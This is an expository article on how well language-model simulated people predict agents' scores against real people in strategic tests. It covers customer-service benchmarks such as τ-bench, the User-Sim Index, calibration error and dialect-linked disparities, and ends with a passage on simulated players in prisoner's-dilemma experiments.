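# The Validity of Language Models as Stand-ins for People in Strategic Tests

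## How a strategic score depends on who plays the other side

A strategic test measures how well an AI system does when the result also depends on someone else's choices, as when it haggles over a price, tries to change a listener's mind, bids against a rival or helps a customer sort out an order. The AI system being tested is the agent under test. Whoever fills the other role is the counterpart, who may be an opponent, a partner, a customer or a target of persuasion. Researchers usually want to know how the agent would do with some group of real people, the target population, but many tests replace those people with simulated people, which are language models instructed to act as humans. A simulated person that plays the customer or user of an assistant is called a user simulator. Whether a score against simulated people predicts the score against real ones has to be measured, and the answer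 differs from test to test.

### Why tests use simulated people, and how to build one

The first reasons to use a model in place of a person are money and time. In *τ-bench*, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, the model that played the customer cost 23 cents per task (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) put real people into the same kind of task. Each participant needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, and the researchers had to find about forty participants for every group they compared.

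A simulated customer can also bring the same request to the agent eight times with no memory of earlier attempts. Yao and colleagues used this to measure reliability. Their best agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task all eight times was below 25%. One human volunteer could hardly play the customer in the repeated test, since anyone would remember the task after a round or two.

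Some tests should not be run on volunteers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure orders participants to give another person what they believe are increasingly strong electric shocks. They also point out that experiments on what to say to a suicidal person would lead to deaths. Testing whether an AI system can defraud people raises a similar ethical problem.

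For each task in τ-bench, a language model plays a customer by following a short written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the model is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages brief. The instruction gives the model a role, some private information, a goal and some personality. At every turn the model receives the instruction and the conversation so far and generates the customer's next message, with enough randomness that two runs of the same task differ. It cannot see the agent's lookups in the shop's database. After the customer signals the end of the conversation, a program checks that the final state of the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages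 contained the figures the customer wanted. For a bargaining test, a designer would replace the shopping list with a seller's lowest acceptable price and keep most of the rest.

### Early history: models as experimental subjects

The idea of using language models as experimental subjects dates from 2022 and early 2023, when the models were mostly versions of GPT-3. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 first-person backstories with the demographic traits of survey respondents and had it answer as those people. They called this method silicon sampling. It depends on a property they called algorithmic fidelity, which means that the model can reproduce the differing attitudes of many groups rather than a single average view.

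Aher and colleagues simulated people's actions rather than their opinions, using experiments that included the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They used ten thousand pairs of names to represent the players. The largest model tested accepted offers about as often as people did, while smaller models accepted equally often whatever the offer was. In the Milgram simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original experiment.

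*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) calls a language model used in place of a person *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. A researcher gives the model an endowment, information and preferences, then observes its choices. The paper proposes this mainly as a cheap way to pilot experiments and says the results still need to be confirmed with people.

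Later work on surveys has been less encouraging. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up silicon samples, and the set-ups that best matched human data mostly used little or no demographic information, even though the method is built on demographic backstories. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results. A strategic test demands more than a survey because the simulated person has to react as people would to whatever the agent tries, including moves that no researcher has tried on people.

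### The score gap

Let u(a, c) be the payoff that agent a earns against counterpart c, in whatever unit the test uses: money kept, tasks solved, opinions shifted. The agent's score over a population P is its expected payoff against a counterpart drawn at random from P:

V(a; P) = E[u(a, c)], with c drawn from P.

Now let P be the target population and Q the simulated one. The score gap is

G(a) = V(a; Q) − V(a; P).

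A positive gap is called inflation, because the agent looks better than it is, and a negative gap is called deflation. Q also changes with the choice of model. When Seshadri and colleagues swapped only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate went from 67.0% with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

If the gap between scores against simulated and real people is the same for every agent, the simulation still shows which of two agents is better, but its scores cannot be used as absolute numbers. A company cannot use them to forecast how many customers its agent will satisfy, and a regulator cannot use them to apply a rule such as "no release if the system persuades more than a tenth of its listeners".

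For most purposes, a simulation that reverses the ranking of two agents is worse than one that misstates their scores but keeps the order. Suppose agent a leads agent b by D points in simulation, and let G be an agent's simulated score minus its score with real people. With real people, a's lead is D − (G(a) − G(b)), so the order flips exactly when a's gap exceeds b's by more than D. A reversal makes leaderboards wrong and can lead to the weaker system being deployed. It can also misdirect training against simulated people, because training repeatedly selects strategies by their simulated scores.

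Simulated users can reverse the order in which people rank models, at least where the score is a user's satisfaction or preference. *PRISM-X* (2026) had people rank four versions of a model and then simulated the ranking in two ways. One simulation recovered the human order, and the other swapped the top two versions, which were close in the human ranking. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, simulated and human rankings mostly agreed (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 for two simulators), but a few models moved several places.

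Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared each ranking with one derived from real users' reactions. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of agent pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator reached 0.67, which means it put about six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The simulator whose overall behaviour was closest to that of real users reached 0.44, or about ten wrong pairs. So a simulator that behaves more like real users can still be worse at ranking agents. One transcript suggests how this can happen. A simulated user wanted a logo and a banner, and called the result "perfect" both when one agent delivered image files and when another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere.

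### An invented ultimatum game

In a made-up example, an agent proposes how to split 100 points, and the responder accepts any offer at or above a private threshold. An agent that always offers x earns, on average, 100 − x multiplied by the share of responders whose threshold is x or lower, so the same strategy can score differently against different populations.

Half of the real responders accept any offer of at least 10 points out of 100, and the other half have a threshold of 50. A designer who knows only the average builds simulated responders who all have a threshold of 30. Offering 30 then earns 70 points in simulation, where everybody accepts, but an average of 35 with real people, because half of them refuse. Offering 50 earns 50 with either group. The agent that offers 30 therefore wins the simulated test by 20 points but would lose by 15 with real people. This happens because the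 simulated responders have the same average threshold as the real ones but lack their heterogeneity, the differences in behaviour between members of a population.

| Offer | Real people (half 10, half 50) | Simulated, all 30 | Simulated, all 10 | Simulated, half 0 and half 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 30 | 35 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

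Lowering every simulated threshold to 10 makes the simulated responders more cooperative than people. The stingiest agent in the table then comes first with 90 points, twice what it would earn from people, and the agent that offers 50, which does best with real responders, comes last. The stingy agent scored nothing when every threshold was 30, so changing the thresholds without changing the agent moves the gap between its simulated score and its score with people from −45 to +45.

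In the last column, the simulated population has the right spread but is 10 points too low. Agents that offer 10, 30 or 50 score the same in simulation as with people. Only the agent that offers 40 scores differently, earning 60 points in simulation and 30 with people. A simulator that passed a check with three agents can therefore still fail badly with a fourth, and an agent trained in simulation would quickly find the 40-point offer.

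### Too cooperative, too uniform, too predictable

Critics of simulated people make three complaints that often run together. They are separate claims, and each needs its own test.

Simulated people are too cooperative if, on average, they concede, accept, disclose or contribute more than the target population does in the same situation. An agent tested against them gets more concessions than it would get from real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar effect in customer service, where the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. However, when Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested three models on simple two-player games in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, one model cooperated less than people had.

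A test for uniformity has to compare whole distributions, because uniformity concerns how much individuals differ. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge price rises of four sizes from six political standpoints, a hundred times for each combination. In about half of the combinations, all hundred answers were identical. Simulated socialists answered differently from simulated libertarians, but a hundred simulated socialists often gave the same answer. An agent tested against such a population can look skilled by using a single approach that happens to suit the one type it meets.

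Finally, predictability concerns how a single counterpart behaves over time. A researcher can fit the same forecasting method to the past moves of simulated and real people and compare how often it wrongly predicts the next move. An agent that has found a predictable opponent's pattern keeps winning for as long as the pattern lasts. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that simulated players reason about the other players at one fixed depth throughout a repeated game, whereas people revise theirs.

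The last two complaints are easy to confuse, but the obvious remedy for uniformity, making the model pick its words more randomly, shows why they should be kept separate. According to Teo, this widens the spread of opening moves but does not recreate the mix of different reasoners behind human play. The difference doesn't matter in a single round of the ultimatum game. If every simulated responder chooses with equal odds between a threshold of 10 and one of 50 in each round, any given offer succeeds exactly as often as it would with the real population, so every fixed offer earns its true score.

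Over many rounds with the same responder, the difference between real people and coin-tossers matters a great deal. Suppose an agent opens with 10, keeps offering 10 if the responder accepts, and otherwise offers 50 from then on. If real people keep their thresholds, the agent soon earns 90 per round from half of them and 50 from the other half, an average of 70. With the coin-tossers, the first response doesn't predict later ones, so the agent averages only 47.5, less than an agent that offers 50 every time. The simulation therefore hides the first agent's skill at finding out what kind of responder it faces.

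### How simulated people can make an agent look worse

Scores can also be deflated for a more ordinary reason. Some strategic skill consists of profiting from other people's mistakes, and simulated people may not make those mistakes. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With the more recent models, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to questions on which real people's guesses vary widely, an effect they call hyper-accuracy distortion. A trader or card player that profits from bad estimates would have few to exploit against such opponents, so it would score lower than it would against real people.

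A cooperative simulated customer can also lower an agent's score by not objecting to its mistakes. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which the customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one with a particular power source. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, the simulated customer approved it without checking its features, and the agent failed the task. A real customer might have read the description and complained, giving the agent a second chance.

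Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers in one benchmark understated an agent's success with people on some retail tasks and overstated it on others. They grouped tasks by how often the agent had solved them in five runs with simulated customers. On tasks it had never solved, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had solved three times, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this is an artefact of the sorting. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will still fail five runs in a row in 59% of cases, so new simulated runs would also have produced some successes on the tasks it had never solved. Each group also contained only three tasks. But a true success rate near 31% would produce five straight failures only about 16% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average,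 so a benchmark's overall score can be nearly correct even when its scores for hard and moderately difficult tasks are wrong.

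## Customer service: the same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

In early 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with real people and kept the agent, tasks and scoring the same. Customer service is therefore one of the few settings where researchers have directly measured the difference in scores between simulated and real people.

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent has a written company policy, and software tools for looking up and changing orders, payments and reservations. The automatic check at the end of each conversation gives a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and this number is the reward.

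The tasks are strategic in a limited sense. Customers have private information, often a list of fallbacks, which the agent learns only as the customer mentions them. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160, and hopes to split the payment over two cards. If that is impossible, the customer would cancel the most expensive item, failing that switch everything to the cheapest version, and as a last resort cancel the whole order. Some customers also want things the policy forbids, and can keep pushing for them. But the agent gains nothing from a customer's loss, so the tasks are less like haggling than like cooperation between two parties who know different things.

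The reward is a poor measure of how well an agent resists pressure. When an agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that ends every conversation immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

### Agent success with people and with simulators

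For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each read a customer's instruction and played that customer in a chat with the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate batches of participants each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent, three times each. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and four were specialised models trained to act like users or to sound human.

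Most of the general-purpose simulators gave the agent a higher success rate than the 63.6% it achieved with people. The highest rate was 77.8%, which is 14.2 percentage points higher. That gap is larger than the typical one because it comes from the highest of 31 rates. But chance cannot explain it, because the sampling error on a rate from 495 conversations is only about 2 points.

Newer simulators have not removed the problem. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. They also ran three other models as customers with the benchmark's ordinary prompt. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from the human figure by 9 points. With Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the difference was 21 points each. The paper reports only the size of these differences,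 so they do not show whether the simulators made the agent look better or worse than it was.

People interacted with only one agent in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so the study doesn't show whether the gap differs between agents and could reverse a ranking. The researchers repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators that had been most like people mostly still ranked highest. No new people took part, so it is unknown how Gemini would have scored with them.

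### How the simulated customers behaved

Real customers wrote short messages and gave information when the agent asked for it. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o in the customer's role. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It also hedged twice as often as people (in 14.6% of messages against 7.3%) and changed its plan more than twice as often (19.1% against 8.4%). People were more likely to accuse the agent or complain that a fee was ridiculous.

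In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order the purifier belonged to. The conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o needed only three turns as the customer. It answered in full sentences, then confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message.

A simulated customer's cooperation can hide an agent's mistake. In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation and refused to confirm any changes. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one on the screen.

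Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. The success rates fit that conclusion, but the comparison doesn't establish which of the customers' habits make the tasks easier. Supplying the order number early plausibly does, but it is much less clear that saying "please" does. The study's counts of emotion and accusation also cover every customer message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so they don't measure how customers respond to errors.

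The second study supports only some of these differences. Seshadri and colleagues found politeness markers in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages, compared with 19.9% of people's, and questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. But the conversations were about equally long, and so were the messages, which averaged 13.4 words for simulated customers and between 11 and 15 for the various groups of people. The excess politeness appears in both studies, whereas the wordiness may depend on the participants or the chat interface.

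The agent scored lower with all four specialised models than the 63.6% it scored with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models were too weak to follow complicated instructions, not because they were realistically difficult customers. They point to the models' relatively low scores on the User-Sim Index, their overall measure of how closely a simulator resembles real users. Kantharuban and Mueller's follow-up study gives this explanation some support. They sorted failed conversations by who was at fault, and the customer's share of the blame differed from the human figure by 54 points with UserLM, compared with 8 to 14 points with ordinary models. So a simulator can lower the agent's score for reasons that have little to do with how people behave.

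### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators on one scale, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts concern behaviour: communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each part averages several features, such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

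100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness rate of 49.0%, against 15.3% for people, scores about 48.

The fifth part is the calibration error, which Seshadri and colleagues adapted from a measure of how well a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts tasks into groups by difficulty and compares the agent's success rates within each group:

CE = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

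Here wᵢ is the weight of group i, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones with simulated customers, but 70% and 50% with people. Both averages are 60%, so the overall score gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points, because it counts only the size of each group's gap, not its direction. It therefore cannot show whether simulated customers inflate or deflate the agent's scores.

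The last part, E, measures how closely a model's ratings of the service match people's ratings. The whole index is

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − CE) + E] / 6,

where D1 to D4 are the behaviour scores and CE is a fraction. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

When the researchers compared batches of people with one another, the index came to 92.7.

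The index is a better guide to whether a simulator sounds like customers in general than to whether its scores are right, because only one sixth of it concerns the agent's success. GPT-5.1 had one of the higher index values, 73.5, but a calibration error of 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3 and a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between batches of people. Chance alone would produce an error of roughly that size with one conversation per task in each batch, so it doesn't imply deep disagreement among human customers.

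Another limitation is that the behaviour scores compare averages, so they don't measure differences between customers. If half of all real customers were polite in every message and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in half of its messages in every conversation would match them perfectly on politeness.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behaviour by giving GPT-5-mini a persona prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks.

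| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Customer's words that came in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages with uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

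The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also made the simulator far too uncertain, and did not make it frustrated as instructed. One possible reason is that models take handwritten instructions about behaviour to unnatural extremes. *RealUserSim*, a project that builds simulated users from records of real conversations, reports this tendency and finds that the extremes vary from model to model.

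With only 50 tasks, the exact rise in calibration error is uncertain, but the same thing happened in the follow-up study. Among the methods Kantharuban and Mueller tried with GPT-5.4 Mini, the one that produced the most natural-looking customers missed the human success rate by 22 points, while the ordinary prompt missed it by 9. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more human while also making the task harder or easier than it is for people.

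### A second study, in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They drew 18 retail tasks from six difficulty groups, defined by how many of five runs succeeded when GPT-4o played both agent and customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would behave as themselves.

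The swing of almost 9 points from changing only the simulated customer came mostly from one model. With GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer, rates across all 115 retail tasks were between 67% and 71%, and only Sonnet 4.5 gave a much higher rate. Simulator choice mattered less in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test in which a coding agent can ask a simulated user for help. The standard deviation across simulators was 2.2 points, although the agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. A user who mainly answers questions probably influences the result less than a customer who steers the whole conversation.

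By construction, the agent's average success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% with simulated customers. With American participants it was 45.2%, so simulation inflated the average by about 5 points. The calibration error was much larger, at 15.1 points. More than half of it came from two of the six equally weighted groups of tasks. On tasks the agent had never solved in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, a difference of 30.8 points. On tasks it had solved three times out of five in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a difference of 21.0 points. Together, these two groups contributed (30.8 + 21.0) / 6, or about 8.6 points, to the calibration error.

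The average for the United States also hides a large difference between White participants who speak Standard American English and Black participants who speak African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Success with people | Average score gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
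| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

On average, the same simulation was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but overestimated the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by more than 10 points. The gap in success between the two groups was larger among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded with 52.1% of the Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers, although there were only 22 people in the latter group. The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small enough to be chance.

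The cause of the disparity is unclear. Dialect and race coincided completely in the American sample, so their effects cannot be separated. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and were equally polite. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. A company that tested its agent only on these simulated customers would not detect this difference.

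### How much is regression to the mean?

Seshadri and colleagues concluded that simulated customers make an agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks and better than it is on moderately difficult ones. But they had sorted the tasks by the simulator's results, so regression to the mean would produce some of this difference in any new attempts, whoever played the customer. The size of that effect can be estimated.

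The benchmark's leaderboard, which Yao and colleagues publish, has the necessary figures for GPT-4o on retail tasks. Its average chance of solving a task once was 0.604. Its chances of solving the same task two, three and four times in a row were 0.491, 0.430 and 0.383. If each task has its own fixed chance of success p, these four numbers are the averages of p, p², p³ and p⁴. They determine how often a task that has just failed three times will succeed on the next simulated run:

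E[p(1 − p)³] / E[(1 − p)³] = (0.604 − 3 × 0.491 + 3 × 0.430 − 0.383) / (1 − 3 × 0.604 + 3 × 0.491 − 0.430) ≈ 0.16.

After five failures the chance must be lower still. Estimating how much lower requires an assumption about how p varies between tasks. A beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fits the four leaderboard figures closely with parameters 0.54 and 0.35. It predicts a success rate of (k + 0.54) / 5.9 for a task with k successes in five runs.

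For tasks that never succeeded, the predicted success rate is about 9%, so regression to the mean explains perhaps 9 of the 30.8 points, and hardly more than 16. For tasks that succeeded three times out of five, the predicted rate is 60%. These tasks were already close to the average, so regression to the mean explains none of the fall to 39.0%.

A group of three tasks can be unrepresentative. Under the fitted curve, three tasks with no successes would have a true average as high as 30.8% only about once in a hundred draws, so deflation on the hardest tasks is probably real. The evidence for inflation on moderately difficult tasks is much weaker, because three tasks from the 60% group would miss their prediction by 21 points or more about one time in fifteen, and this group stood out because its gap was large. Data from the other countries cannot resolve this uncertainty, because participants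 there attempted the same 18 tasks.

One possible explanation for the results on the hardest tasks is that simulated customers are too uniform. A simulated customer that describes a request in nearly the same way every time can lead the agent into the same mistake on all five runs, while some people will happen to phrase the request in a way that works.

The same calculation casts doubt on Seshadri and colleagues' conclusion that a task's difficulty depends on the prompt. They told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly and ran the 18 tasks again, and 11 moved to a different difficulty group. But the fitted curve predicts that about ten would have moved even with the original prompt, because five runs are too few to place a task reliably in one of six groups.

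The calibration error changed too, falling by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rising by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers had re-sorted the tasks using the new runs, so some of that change must also be noise. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by grouping tasks by the agent's average success across all of their simulators, so chance variation in one simulator's runs had little effect on the groups.

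### Role-playing customers and an unreliable reward

The people in both studies were playing customers with problems they had only read about in a paragraph, such as a broken thermostat or a flight to catch. This may have lowered the agent's success with people, because a participant can easily overlook a condition that a real customer would care about.

There is some evidence that customers' mistakes helped lower the agent's score with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated customers. If these shares held for all failures, the customer alone caused about 34% of all conversations with people to fail, and about 20%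 of those with simulated customers. The agent alone caused about 13% and 24% to fail. On this rough estimate, the agent scored lower with people even though it was solely to blame for fewer of the failures.

Whether the customers' errors should count against the simulation depends on their cause. Real customers are often vague or change their minds, and an agent has to cope with that. Forgetting the third condition in a written script, however, is an error caused by the experiment's setup. If many failures came from such errors, the studies overstate how much simulated customers inflate the agent's score.

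Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by having GPT-5 read every conversation and keeping only those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a trial on 51 conversations that an author had judged, 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted were good, but it also rejected six good ones. The filter probably raised the agent's measured success with people, but a gap remained. On the other hand, acting may have made the participants easier to deal with than real customers, because people with no money at stake have less reason to get angry or to keep demanding a refund that the rules forbid.

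A separate problem is that the reward often did not match participants' own judgments of whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. Since 63.6% of conversations received a reward of 1, the reward and the participants' judgments differed in about 47% of all conversations.

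The participants were not always right, because they couldn't see the database. An agent might have exchanged the wrong lamp while assuring them everything was in order. But the reward also counts some outcomes that would satisfy a customer as failures, since it accepts only one final state. The 14-point inflation is a gap in how often the agent produced the expected database entries, but the gap in customer satisfaction could be quite different.

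An agent can also earn a reward because the simulated customer breaks its instructions, for example by giving away information it was supposed to withhold. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of how faithfully simulators stick to their goals, examined such conversations in τ-bench's retail tasks and another set of service dialogues. In the worst combination of simulator and model, 64.7% of the conversations with a misbehaving customer still passed. Even with the largest model tested, more than 40% of such conversations passed when the existing simulators were used.

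Asking a model to rate the service does not solve the problem. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants. Compared with their ratings, it overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was also somewhat less likely than the participants to say that the agent had completed the task.

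## Social dilemmas: are simulated people too cooperative?

Unlike in the customer-service tasks, each player in a social dilemma earns more by acting selfishly, but everyone earns less if they all do so than if they all cooperate. A counterpart that cooperates too readily would therefore make a selfish agent look better than it is.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

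Repeating the game lets players reward cooperation and punish defection. But if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't earn cooperation in the last, so nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate in that round either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. In the networked version, each player has several neighbours, chooses one action for all of them in each round, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

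### How people play

People cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of one-shot games in which people cooperated about 37% of the time. In games with a known number of rounds, people typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a grid where each had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents per neighbour, and defecting against a cooperator paid 10. Anyone facing a defector got nothing whether they cooperated or defected, which makes this a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation began above 50% and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off.

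Most of the volunteers were what the researchers call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had, and if anything slightly less likely. Others ignored their neighbours. In the last part of the experiment, 33 of the 169 defected in every round and six cooperated in every round.

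### The early reputation for generosity

Early tests suggested that language models were more generous than this. When Horton and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model no instructions about what to value, it consistently chose the split with the largest total payoff. To match human choices, they had to make 52% of their simulated players selfish. In their review, Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4 cooperated more than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that when models differed from people, the models were usually more cooperative. Those results concern GPT-3 and GPT-4, and more recent models do not share a common tendency.

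### Nine models in the seats of 1,229 students

In one of the most direct comparisons, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran a large networked experiment with language models in place of people. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had published the original in 2012. Its players were 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. Of these, 625 played on a lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network, where each had between two and 16. Both groups also played a control version that reshuffled their neighbours every round.

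The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. The researchers instructed each model as a volunteer in a social experiment, telling it to maximise its own earnings and that its neighbours were human. They report that this last detail changed the models' behaviour substantially. They called the two options green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game. After each round, a simulated player saw its own last choice and payoff and those of its neighbours.

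The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and kept the one whose cooperation came closest to people's, a version of Meta's Llama 4. They then compared it with the students in all four settings.

| Setting | People: mean cooperation | Llama 4: mean cooperation | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
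| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The simulated players cooperated less than the students in three settings and more in one. Results from the other models also offer little support for the idea that simulated people cooperate too much. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B was the most cooperative of the nine and, according to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the second-closest match to people. If both rankings refer to average cooperation, the seven models that matched people less closely must all have cooperated less than people did, because any model between people and Qwen3 would have been a closer match than Qwen3.

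Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the human game, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation among the students fell from about 60% to about 35%. On the lattice, the simulated and human cooperation levels over time had a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation for changes from one round to the next was only 0.28.

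Llama 4 also cooperated about equally on the two fixed networks, as the students had, but this match is weak evidence of realism. The prediction that networks affect cooperation comes from models in which players imitate successful neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated the mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators seen in experiments, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks. The lack of a network effect therefore suggests that Llama 4 was not simply imitating successful neighbours, but gives little evidence of what it was doing instead.

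### Why the averages matched better than the individuals

On the lattice, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 0.170 among the students and 0.069 among the simulated players. Chance alone would produce almost all of the simulated spread. If every player tossed the same weighted coin, cooperating with probability 0.291 in each of 50 rounds, the standard deviation would be

√(0.291 × 0.709 / 50) ≈ 0.064.

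Fifty rounds is an assumption, but the three parts of the similar experiment by Grujić and colleagues lasted between 47 and 60.

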